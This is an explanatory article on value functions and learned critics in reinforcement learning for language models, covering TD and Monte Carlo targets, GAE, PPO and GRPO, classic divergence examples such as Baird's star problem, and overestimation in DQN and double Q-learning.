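# Value function instability and learned critics in language model reinforcement learning

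## What is a value function, and what does a critic do in language model training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its behaviour, without examples of correct behaviour to copy. Many of its algorithms rely on a value function, which gives the reward the system can expect from a given situation onwards if it keeps behaving as it does now. Developers apply reinforcement learning to large language models after pretraining, for instance to make them follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), dates its use on language models at scale to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO normally trains two networks together, the language model and a critic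 that estimates the value function.

A critic helps because the reward comes late. A response may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), but a grader typically gives the whole response a single score. The critic forecasts that score at every token, which can show where the response started going better or worse than expected.

### Text generation as a decision process

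Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, a rule for moving between states, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Yang and colleagues apply this framework to text in the usual way. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition appends that token, so all the randomness comes from the policy $\pi$, the rule that gives each possible action its probability. Here the policy is the language model. An episode is one full response. Since responses have finite length, trainers commonly set $\gamma = 1$.

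Reward is usually zero at every token but the last. A common exception is a small penalty at each token for diverging from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes this per-token penalty as the standard approach in PPO.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, each digit is its own token, and the model answers with exactly three digits. The answer "408" receives a reward of 1, and any other answer receives 0.

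The return $G_t$ is the total (discounted) reward from step $t$ to the end. Three further quantities are averages of it, or differences between averages:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t\text{ from state }s],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t\text{ from state }s\text{ if the next action is }a],\qquad A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

$V$ is the state value, $Q$ the action value, and $A$ the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If the model has written "40" and writes "8" next six times in ten, the value of that state is 0.6. Writing "8" has an action value of 1 and an advantage of 0.4, and every other digit has an advantage of −0.6. The value depends on the policy as well as the state, so if further training makes the model write "8" nine times in ten, the value of the same text rises to 0.9.

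Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a real model, but researchers can estimate them. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) sample several independent continuations of the same partial response and average their rewards. If the reward is 0 or 1, that average is the success rate. Doing this at every token of every training response would take a lot of compute, so PPO trains a network to predict the average instead. The network computes all its estimates from shared parameters rather than storing a separate number for each possible text (function approximation), so an update meant for one state also changes the estimates for others.

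### Where the training targets come from

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) compares two basic targets that a critic can be trained to predict. A Monte Carlo target is the observed return. A one-step temporal-difference (TD) target is the next reward plus the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

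Suppose the model writes "408", and the critic's estimates along the way were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4:

| Text so far | Critic's estimate | One-step TD target | Monte Carlo target |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| prompt, "4" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| prompt, "40" | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of target agree only in the last row, where the response ends and there is no next state to estimate. In the row above it, the TD target is the critic's estimate of the next state's value, 0.4. The true value is 0.6, so training on this target passes the error from one estimate to another. One-step updates also carry the final reward back slowly, and this first round carries it only to the last state.

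Monte Carlo targets contain no such error, but they are noisy. If the model had written "401", all three targets would have been 0, even though the three states were the same. One can also mix the two methods by taking several observed rewards before using the critic's estimate. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the mixture.

On-policy data come from the policy that the trainer is currently evaluating or improving, while off-policy data come from another source, such as an older version of the model, a different model or a stored collection of human text. Off-policy data, bootstrapping and function approximation together form the "deadly triad", which can make value estimates diverge.

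### The policy gradient, and why a baseline does no harm

PPO belongs to the family of policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. The basic recipe raises the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to how well things went afterwards:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is right on average and very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract from $G_t$ a baseline $b(s_t)$, some guess at the return that does not depend on the action. The subtraction leaves the average untouched, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 whatever $\theta$ is:

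$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

That line holds even if $b$ is a poor guess. A good guess reduces the variance and a terrible one may increase it, but neither changes the expected gradient. The usual choice is an estimate of $V(s)$, which makes the weight on each token an estimate of its advantage.

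The critic's errors cancel only where its estimate is subtracted from the return. When the estimate also replaces part of the return, as in a TD target, its errors can bias the gradient. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) regard this bias as worse than variance, because more samples will average out noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution however many samples there are.

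Their estimator, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), makes the trade-off adjustable. It starts from the TD error at each step, which is the TD target minus the current estimate, and adds up the errors from step $t$ to the final step $T$ with shrinking weights:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},$$

where $V(s_{T+1})=0$ because the episode is over. At $\lambda=0$ only the first error counts, and the estimate leans on the critic as heavily as it can. At $\lambda=1$ with $\gamma=1$ and a single final reward $R$, the sum telescopes. Each $V(s_{t+1})$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all that survives is

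$$\hat A_t=\big(V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)+\dots+\big(R-V(s_T)\big)=R-V(s_t).$$

So the critic is now only a baseline. In the toy case, the three TD errors are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. They sum to 0.5, which is the reward (1) minus the first estimate (0.5).

The true advantage of writing the second digit, "0", after "4" cannot be negative, since every correct answer includes it. GAE with $\lambda=0$ nevertheless gives it −0.3, while $\lambda=1$ gives +0.3 and $\lambda=0.95$ gives 0.27. The positive sign at $\lambda=1$ is partly luck. Averaged over everything the model might write next, the $\lambda=1$ estimate for "0" is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, which is negative because the critic's value of 0.7 is too high. But the same 0.7 is subtracted for every other digit, and those digits always lead to a reward of 0, so their estimate is −0.7. The difference of 0.6 in favour of "0" is therefore exactly right.

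At $\lambda=0$ there is no such guarantee. If the critic assigned a value of 0.5 to the text "41", which cannot lead to a correct answer, the digit "1" would score −0.2 and "0" would score −0.3. Training would then favour the wrong digit, however much data it used.

On simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best performance with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, and they found the bias at $\lambda=0$ too large. Those tasks gave a reward at every timestep, so the same range may not work for text.

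### One iteration of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for taking several gradient steps on each batch of data. Doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large changes in the policy. For a language model, one iteration of the method works as follows.

1. The current model, with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a grader scores them.
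2. The critic estimates the value at every token position, and GAE turns rewards and estimates into an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each token.
3. The trainer takes several passes over the batch in small pieces, updating the model to increase the clipped objective

$$\mathbb{E}_t[L_t],\qquad L_t=\begin{cases}\hat A_t\,\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t\ge 0\\ \hat A_t\,\max(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t<0\end{cases}\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}},$$

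where $p_t$ is the probability that the model now gives to the token it wrote at step $t$, and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the same token had under $\theta_{\text{old}}$.

4. The critic, with parameters $\phi$, takes gradient steps to reduce its squared error $(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat G_t)^2$, averaged over all token positions, where the target is $\hat G_t=\hat A_t+V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_t)$.
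5. The updated model becomes the new $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and the old responses go in the bin.

The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how far a token's probability has moved since sampling. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 without clipping, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

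The advantages in step 2 have to be computed with the critic as it was before step 4. Schulman's 2015 paper explains why with an extreme case. If the critic has already fitted the batch perfectly, every TD error is zero, so the policy gradient is zero too.

The critic's target also depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, it is the one-step TD target. At $\lambda=1$, with $\gamma=1$ and only a final reward, it is that reward at every token of the response. Li and colleagues caution that the true value can still rise and fall from token to token, because it is an average over many possible continuations.

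Clipping creates a small exception to the baseline theorem. The theorem still applies at the first gradient step, because every $\rho_t$ equals 1 and the clipped objective has the ordinary policy gradient. On later steps, whether a token is clipped depends partly on the sign of its advantage, so a critic wrong enough to flip that sign can change the expected update even at $\lambda=1$.

### GRPO: the same idea without a critic

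A critic for a language model is typically another network of about the same size, with the memory and computing bill to match. *DeepSeekMath* gives that as one reason for dropping it, and adds that a score on the last token alone may make it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. Its replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), scores them all, and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

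$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is now the number of responses in the group. If half of them are right, the tokens of each correct response get +1 and those of each wrong response get −1. The clipped objective is the same as in PPO, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model moves out of the reward and into the loss. In effect GRPO estimates the value once, at the prompt, and uses that figure all the way through the response. According to Yang and colleagues, critic-free methods of this kind have become the default for language models, the reverse of the situation in the rest of reinforcement learning.

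### What the critic is not, and how to grade it

The critic is a different model from the reward model, though trainers often start it from a copy of the reward model's weights. A reward model scores a finished response, usually after training on human comparisons between responses, and its score need not depend on which model wrote the text. A critic takes an unfinished response and predicts the score the current policy will get, so it has to be updated as the policy changes. If the reward model overrates flattery, a perfect critic will predict high scores for flattering drafts, because it predicts the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones. In mathematics or programming, a checker or a set of tests can supply the reward, so there may be no reward model, but PPO still has a critic.

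A common measure of a critic's quality is explained variance. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, define it as

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(G-\hat V(s)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate. A critic that outputs the same number everywhere scores 0. A negative score means that its predictions add more variation than they remove.

Even the exact value function has an explained variance below 1 when outcomes are partly random. If half the states in a batch have a true value of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, a perfect critic explains only 4% of the variance of a 0-or-1 reward. Explained variance also doesn't detect constant errors, so a critic that is 0.3 too high everywhere scores the same as one that is exactly right. A constant error is harmless in a baseline but can cause problems in a bootstrapped target.

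When the critic serves only as a baseline, a bad estimate mostly adds noise, but with bootstrapping it can push the policy in the wrong direction. For language models, the remaining questions are whether the estimates can grow without limit or settle on wrong numbers, and whether such failures change what the model learns or only how efficiently it learns.

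## Why can value estimates grow without limit?

If every response earns a reward between 0 and 1, no true value lies outside that range, so a critic that outputs 50 is wrong. Training on observed returns would pull the estimate back, because the returns always stay within the range. A bootstrapped target may not correct it, because the target includes another estimate that may be just as wrong. In the mid-1990s, several researchers published small problems in which the error in one estimate increases the error in another, and both grow without limit.

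### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published one of the simplest in 1996, in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The critic is linear, which means that it describes each state by fixed numbers (features) and multiplies them by adjustable weights. Here each state has a single feature, 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2, and there is only one weight:

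$$V(1)=w,\qquad V(2)=2w.$$

Setting $w=0$ makes both estimates exactly right, so the critic is perfectly able to represent the truth.

Suppose that $w=10$, $\gamma=0.99$, and the trainer makes a one-step TD update at state 1. The estimate there is 10 and the target is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. In general the TD error is $2\gamma w-w$. A linear TD update changes each weight by the step size $\alpha$ times the TD error times the feature, which gives

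$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(2\gamma-1)w.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, $w$ rises to 10.98. The same update raises state 2's estimate twice as much, from 20 to 21.96, so the TD error grows from 9.8 to about 10.8 instead of shrinking as it would with a fixed target. After 100 such updates, the weight is about 11,500 times its original size. A smaller step size only slows the growth, which happens whenever $\gamma$ is above one half.

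Updates at state 2 work in the opposite direction. The TD error there is $2\gamma w-2w$, and the feature doubles its effect, so the weight changes by $-4\alpha(1-\gamma)w$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is a feeble correction, $-0.04\alpha w$ against $+0.98\alpha w$ for an update at state 1. If a fraction $d$ of all updates go to state 1, the average change in $w$ is $\alpha w$ times

$$d(2\gamma-1)-4(1-d)(1-\gamma).$$

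When the two states receive equal numbers of updates, the estimates diverge for any $\gamma$ above 5/6. At $\gamma=0.99$, they diverge if state 1 receives more than about 4% of the updates, and at $\gamma=0.999$ the threshold is 0.4%.

In each round of the original version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy compute the targets for both states and then choose the $w$ that fits them best by least squares, rather than taking a small step. This gives $w_{\text{new}}=\tfrac65\gamma\,w_{\text{old}}$, which diverges when $\gamma$ is above the same threshold of 5/6. Fitting the targets more carefully doesn't prevent divergence, because the targets change with $w$.

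### Why it matters which states the trainer updates

An agent in this environment passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2. Almost all on-policy updates therefore shrink $w$, and the estimates converge to zero.

The reason is easier to see in the version that *TD Convergence* (2023) analyses, which has a terminal state whose value is fixed at zero. Suppose each visit to state 2 ends the episode with probability $\epsilon$, and $\gamma=1$, as is common for language models. The move from state 1 to state 2 raises $w$ by $\alpha w$, because state 1's estimate is $w$ and its target is state 2's estimate, $2w$. A loop from state 2 to itself changes nothing, because the estimate and the target are both $2w$. The move from state 2 to the terminal state has a target of 0, so it lowers $w$ by $4\alpha w$. An on-policy episode that starts in state 1 contains the first and last of these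 moves exactly once each, so for small steps the net change is $-3\alpha w$.

Off-policy data can contain many examples of the first move and very few of the last. With $\gamma=1$, the weight grows if state 1 gets more than $4\epsilon/(1+4\epsilon)$ of the updates. When $\epsilon=0.01$, this threshold is 3.8%, and state 1's on-policy share is 1%. When $\epsilon=1$, the threshold is 80%, and the on-policy share is 50%. The estimates can therefore diverge even when state 2 always ends the episode and the process never loops. This second case is the closest to text generation, where a response only gets longer and then stops.

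Off-policy data don't always cause divergence. *TD Convergence* shows that for every $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ in this problem, some off-policy distributions allow convergence, though they have to update state 1 less often as $\gamma$ rises or $\epsilon$ falls. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) guarantees convergence for reversible processes if the discount factor is below a limit that depends on the mismatch between the two policies. In a reversible process, the long-run traffic between any two states is the same in both directions. The guarantee doesn't cover text generation, which is not reversible because the model never takes tokens back.

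### The linear convergence theorem

With more states and weights, the same calculation needs matrices. Let $\Phi$ contain one row of features per state, let $D$ be a diagonal matrix of each state's share of the updates, let $P$ hold the policy's transition probabilities, and let $R$ be the vector of expected rewards. The average TD update is then

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(b-Aw),\qquad A=\Phi^\top D(I-\gamma P)\Phi,\qquad b=\Phi^\top D R.$$

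If $w^*$ solves $Aw^*=b$, each update multiplies the gap $w-w^*$ by $I-\alpha A$. The gap shrinks for small enough steps if all the eigenvalues of $A$ have positive real parts. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, the gap grows from almost every starting point. In the two-state problem, $A$ is a single number, $4(1-d)(1-\gamma)-d(2\gamma-1)$, which is the negative of the earlier expression.

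Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that $A$ is positive definite if the trainer samples states in proportion to how often the policy visits them. This means that $w^\top Aw>0$ for every nonzero $w$, so $A$ has no eigenvalues with negative real parts.

One inequality is enough to see why. Take any weights $w$ and let $v=\Phi w$ be the values they produce. Then

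$$w^\top Aw=\sum_s d(s)\,v(s)^2-\gamma\sum_{s,s'}d(s)P(s,s')\,v(s)\,v(s').$$

The product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares, so the double sum is at most

$$\tfrac12\sum_s d(s)\,v(s)^2+\tfrac12\sum_{s'}m(s')\,v(s')^2,\qquad m(s')=\sum_s d(s)P(s,s').$$

Here $d(s')$ is how often the trainer updates the state $s'$, and $m(s')$ is how often $s'$ supplies the next-state estimate in a target. On a long on-policy run the two are equal, because the policy leaves each state as often as it arrives there, so $w^\top Aw$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\sum_s d(s)v(s)^2$. This bound is positive as long as no feature is redundant.

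In off-policy training, a state can appear in many targets but receive few updates itself. In the worst case of the two-state problem, state 2 appears in every target and the trainer never updates it.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy use this property to prove that on-policy linear TD learning converges with probability 1 for every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The main conditions are that the features are not redundant and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Their theorem covers a process that never ends, with $\gamma<1$. Richard Sutton had shown in 1988 that the matrix is also positive definite at $\gamma=1$ for tasks that end.

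They also prove a converse. For any distribution over states chosen in advance, without regard to how the process moves, they can construct a process and a set of features for which sampling from that distribution makes TD diverge.

Convergence doesn't make the estimates accurate, however. The same theorem bounds the root-mean-square error of the final estimates, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. The error is at most

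$$\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. At $\lambda=1$ this factor is 1. At $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100, although a footnote in the paper gives a sharper bound that reduces it to about 7. Both bounds become infinite at $\lambda=0$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An on-policy linear critic won't run away, then, but the more it bootstraps, the further from the best available answer it may settle.

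### Baird's star problem

One might suspect that the two-state critic fails because one weight is too few. Leemon Baird's star problem of 1995 has more weights than states, and it diverges too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a recent summary of it. Five outer states all lead to one inner state, which leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The critic has one weight that all six states share and one more weight for each state:

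$$V(i)=w_0+2w_i\ \ (i=1,\dots,5),\qquad V(6)=2w_0+w_6.$$

With seven weights for six states, this critic can represent any set of six values, including the correct zeros. It still diverges if the trainer updates all the states equally often and $\gamma$ is close to 1.

If every weight starts at 1 except $w_6=10$, the outer states have an estimated value of 3 and the inner state has 12. At $\gamma=0.99$, the TD error is 8.88 in each outer state and −0.12 in the inner one. Updates from the five outer states increase the shared weight, and only the inner state's update decreases it. One sweep through the six states, with a step size of 0.01, raises the outer estimates to about 3.80 and the inner estimate to about 12.88. The target for the outer states has risen by more than their estimates, so their TD error grows to 8.96. For small steps, the estimates eventually diverge whenever $\gamma$ is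 above 14/15.

Refitting all the weights at once would prevent divergence in Baird's problem, but not in the two-state one. Baird's seven weights can match any targets exactly, so a full refit would set each state's value to its target. The values diverge because each update takes only a partial step and changes a weight that the states share, as happens in neural network training. On-policy sampling would also prevent divergence, because a policy that reaches the inner state and stays there produces mostly updates that lower that state's value. Baird instead proposed residual-gradient algorithms, which converge but can settle on a different answer.

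### Removing one ingredient at a time

Both problems contain all three ingredients of what Sutton and Andrew Barto later called the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that any two of them are safe together, which is true for the linear critics considered so far.

Without bootstrapping, the target in the two-state problem is the observed return, which is always 0. An update at state 1 changes $w$ by $-\alpha w$ and an update at state 2 changes it by $-4\alpha w$, so $w$ shrinks however the trainer divides the updates between the states. More generally, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out, training on full returns is gradient descent on an error function that doesn't change between steps. The sampling distribution determines which states the critic fits most closely, but it can't make the estimates diverge. However, if a policy other than the one being evaluated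 chose the actions and the trainer doesn't correct for this, the critic converges to the value of that other policy.

Without function approximation, the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state. An update at state 1 moves $V(1)$ towards $\gamma V(2)$ and does not change $V(2)$. If the trainer never updates state 2, $V(2)$ keeps its wrong initial value and $V(1)$ settles at $\gamma$ times that value, so the error stays finite. If the trainer keeps updating every state, all the entries converge to their true values.

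A table doesn't work for text, where almost every state is new, so the critic has to share what it learns across states. Some forms of sharing don't cause divergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that TD learning converges if the critic divides the states into groups and gives each group a single value, no matter how the trainer samples within a group. The largest error is then at most the widest spread of true values within any group, divided by $1-\gamma$. In the two-state critic, by contrast, raising one value by 1 raises the other by 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes that a small change to the form of the critic can make the two-state example converge, and that published examples of divergence are typically contrived.

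The convergence theorem applies again once off-policy data is removed. The survey uses this to explain why learning succeeded in TD-Gammon but failed in Baird's example. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, bootstrapped and used function approximation, but it learned from games played by its own policy. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover TD-Gammon because its critic was a neural network.

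### An on-policy critic that diverges

The on-policy guarantee does not hold in general for nonlinear critics, and a neural network is nonlinear in its weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show this with a three-state example, which *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) describes in detail. The states form a ring, and at each step the process either stays where it is or moves to the next state, with equal probability. All rewards are zero. The process visits the three states equally often, and the trainer samples them in the same proportions.

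The critic has a single parameter $\theta$, which sets all three values. These values always add up to zero, so one can draw them as a point in a plane, with the correct values at the centre. As $\theta$ increases, the point spirals outward, turning through $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\theta$ radians while its distance from the centre grows like $e^{\epsilon\theta}$, where $\epsilon$ is now a small constant that sets how quickly the spiral widens.

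In this plane, multiplying by $P$ halves the distance to the centre and turns the point by 60 degrees, in the same direction as the spiral. The discounted TD target is therefore less than half as far from the centre as the current estimate. A table of values could move straight towards the target, and would converge. The spiral critic can only move forwards and outwards along the spiral, or backwards and inwards. Because the target is 60 degrees ahead, moving forwards brings the critic closer to it. The critic therefore moves forwards and ends up further from the centre, where the geometry is the same on a larger scale.

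The algebra confirms this. For small steps, $\theta$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$\Big(\tfrac{3\gamma}{8}-\epsilon\big(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\big)\Big)\lVert V\rVert^2,$$

which at $\gamma=0.99$ is positive for every $\epsilon$ below about 0.49. The values diverge from any starting point, although they come from a smooth function with one parameter and the data are perfectly on-policy.

Training on observed returns would also fix this example. The target would be the centre of the spiral, and the estimate would get closer to it by moving backwards along the spiral. Targets that include several observed rewards before the critic's estimate can also work. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, simulated the average update with such targets and found that the estimate converged once they included three rewards. Three steps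 turn the target by 180 degrees, so it is no longer ahead of the estimate.

Adding enough backward moves to the ring also made the spiral converge. In a fully reversible process, on-policy TD is gradient descent on a fixed objective for any critic. Brandfonbrener and Bruna prove that some critic will diverge whenever the matrix $D(I-\gamma P)$ has a non-real eigenvalue, which roughly means that TD updates to a table would rotate the values as well as shrink them. A text generator that appends tokens and then stops never returns to an earlier state. Ordering its states by length makes this matrix triangular, so all its eigenvalues are real. Their construction therefore doesn't apply to text, but this is far from a proof that a nonlinear critic converges there.

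Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call their spiral critic "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether an ordinary neural network could behave like it. Brandfonbrener and Bruna give a partial answer for homogeneous networks, where multiplying every parameter by a positive number $a$ multiplies every output by a fixed power of $a$. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common and simple type of artificial neuron, can have this property. Shrinking the parameters of such a network always shrinks its outputs, which is hardly possible with the spiral critic. With on-policy data, the average size of the network's estimates keeps coming back to within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average size of the rewards.

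That result rules out estimates that grow and never return, but they can still become large between returns. The limit is also high, at 100 times the typical reward for $\gamma=0.99$. And the result doesn't directly cover transformers, the networks usually used for language models and their critics, because attention doesn't scale in this simple way. Brandfonbrener and Bruna prove full convergence under another condition, but it requires more parameters than states, which isn't feasible for text.

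Another approach is to keep the network close to linear. Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Learning with Nonlinear Function Approximation*, rescale the critic so that its parameters hardly move during training, and temporal-difference learning then converges on the spiral example. However, such a network keeps roughly the features it started with, and learning better features is a main reason to use a neural network.

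### When the policy changes during training

All these guarantees are for a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy as the estimates improve, which changes the correct values.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon studies how this affects a linear critic. One of the two algorithms he analyzes is SARSA(0), which learns action values and bootstraps from the next action the policy takes. The policy usually picks the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, and it changes only between episodes. Earlier examples had shown that the weights can oscillate forever. Gordon proves that they still end up in a bounded region and stay there, so they cannot grow without limit.

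His argument builds on the theorem for fixed policies. The policy is fixed during each episode, so the updates move the weights, on average, towards the point where they would settle under that policy. The next episode may have a different policy, and so a different point. But with finitely many states and actions, only finitely many such policies exist, so all these points lie within some bounded region. Weights that stray far enough outside it move back towards it under every policy.

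The same argument doesn't work for Q-learning, whose target uses the highest estimated action value even when the policy takes another action. Q-learning can diverge even with a linear critic. The result also doesn't extend to nonlinear critics. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (2011) constructs examples in which TD and SARSA both diverge with a smooth nonlinear critic and a policy that always picks the action the critic rates highest. Gordon concedes that his region is too large to give much reason to think the estimates are useful.

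*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) describes an agent that chooses once between going left, through states B and D, and going right, through C and E. The true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E, so going right is better. However, the critic uses one value estimate for both B and E, and another for both C and D.

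When the agent goes left, the critic correctly learns 0 for B and 1 for D. C therefore also gets 1, so right looks better. When the agent goes right, the critic correctly learns 2 for C and 3 for E. B therefore gets 3, so left looks better again, and the agent keeps switching forever.

If the true value of D is −1 instead of 1, the outcome is worse. After the agent goes left, the critic estimates 0 for B and −1 for C. After it goes right, the critic estimates 3 for B and 2 for C. Left has the higher estimate both times, so the agent settles on a return of 0 when it could have had 2. This example involves no bootstrapping, and after the choice the critic is exactly right about every state the agent visits. Its errors are all on the path not taken, where it has no data but the agent still relies on its estimates. PPO is less exposed to this failure because it doesn't choose actions by comparing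 the critic's estimates for continuations it has never tried.

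## Does this happen in deep networks, and what prevents it?

The examples of divergence so far have at most six states, and researchers designed them to fail. DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that DeepMind introduced in 2013, combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data on a much larger scale, yet it learned to play many Atari games. Its neural network takes the last four frames of the game and outputs an estimated value for each joystick action. It learns by Q-learning from a replay buffer, a store of past moves mostly made by older versions of the policy.

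### How often the estimates left the possible range

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* tests 336 versions of DQN on 57 Atari games to find out why DQN works. Each version was trained three times on each game, for a total of about 57,000 runs. The versions combine four kinds of bootstrap target, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling from the replay buffer. Every reward was between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could be outside ±100. The paper calls it soft divergence when an estimate left that range during a run.

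No run diverged to the point of numerical overflow, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning showed soft divergence. Estimates often climbed quickly past a million and then usually came back below 100. The same happens in the two-state example if its critic gets one more adjustable weight. The runs lasted 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length for DQN, so they can't rule out divergence later in training.

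The rate depended heavily on the settings. These are the figures for plain Q-learning, averaged over all the other settings:

| Change | Soft divergence before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 observed rewards before bootstrapping, instead of 1 | 94% | 21% |
| Larger network instead of the smallest | 53% | 67% |
| Strongly prioritised replay instead of uniform sampling | 52% | 77% |

The first result fits the theory, because with ten observed rewards in the target, the next estimate has a weight of $0.99^{10}$, about 0.90, instead of 0.99. But the ten rewards come from the actions of an older policy, and these experiments didn't correct for that. Prioritised replay picks moves with large past TD errors more often, which takes the data further from the policy's own distribution.

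Larger networks diverged more often but also played better. The researchers had expected them to be more stable, because they thought a large network would behave more like a table, with less unwanted sharing between states.

Runs with soft divergence generally had low scores. Some played well with value estimates around 1,000, presumably because the actions were still ranked in roughly the right order. The best version overall used plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling.

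### Why the highest of many noisy estimates is too high

Part of the problem comes from the maximum in Q-learning's target. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. With 50,000 actions, a plausible vocabulary size for a language model, the highest averages about 4.2.

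The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't independent or random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider $m$ actions with equal true values and errors that sum to zero. If the mean squared error is $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C=1$, that minimum is 1/3.

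Bootstrapping then adds these errors up. If taking the maximum adds a bias $b$ at every state of an endless task, the estimates settle too high by $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99b$ at $\gamma=0.99$. In practice the bias differs between states and actions, so it can change which action looks best, which an equal bias everywhere would not do. PPO's critic avoids this particular bias because it estimates the value of what the policy does and never takes a maximum over actions.

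Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two sets of estimates on different data. One chooses the action and the other supplies its value:

$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\ \arg\max_a Q_1(s',a)\big).$$

In the ten-action example, the action with the highest $Q_1$ value is the one that $Q_1$ overestimates most. $Q_2$'s error for that action is independent of the choice and averages zero, so the bias disappears. When the true values differ, the action with the highest $Q_1$ value is sometimes an inferior one, and the target tends to be too low instead.

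Double DQN approximates this with the target network that DQN already has, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for thousands of steps between updates. Double DQN chooses the action with the main network and evaluates that action with the copy. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the original DQN overestimated the value of its own policy in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. Double DQN was much more stable in those two games, and it raised the median score across all 49 from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score.

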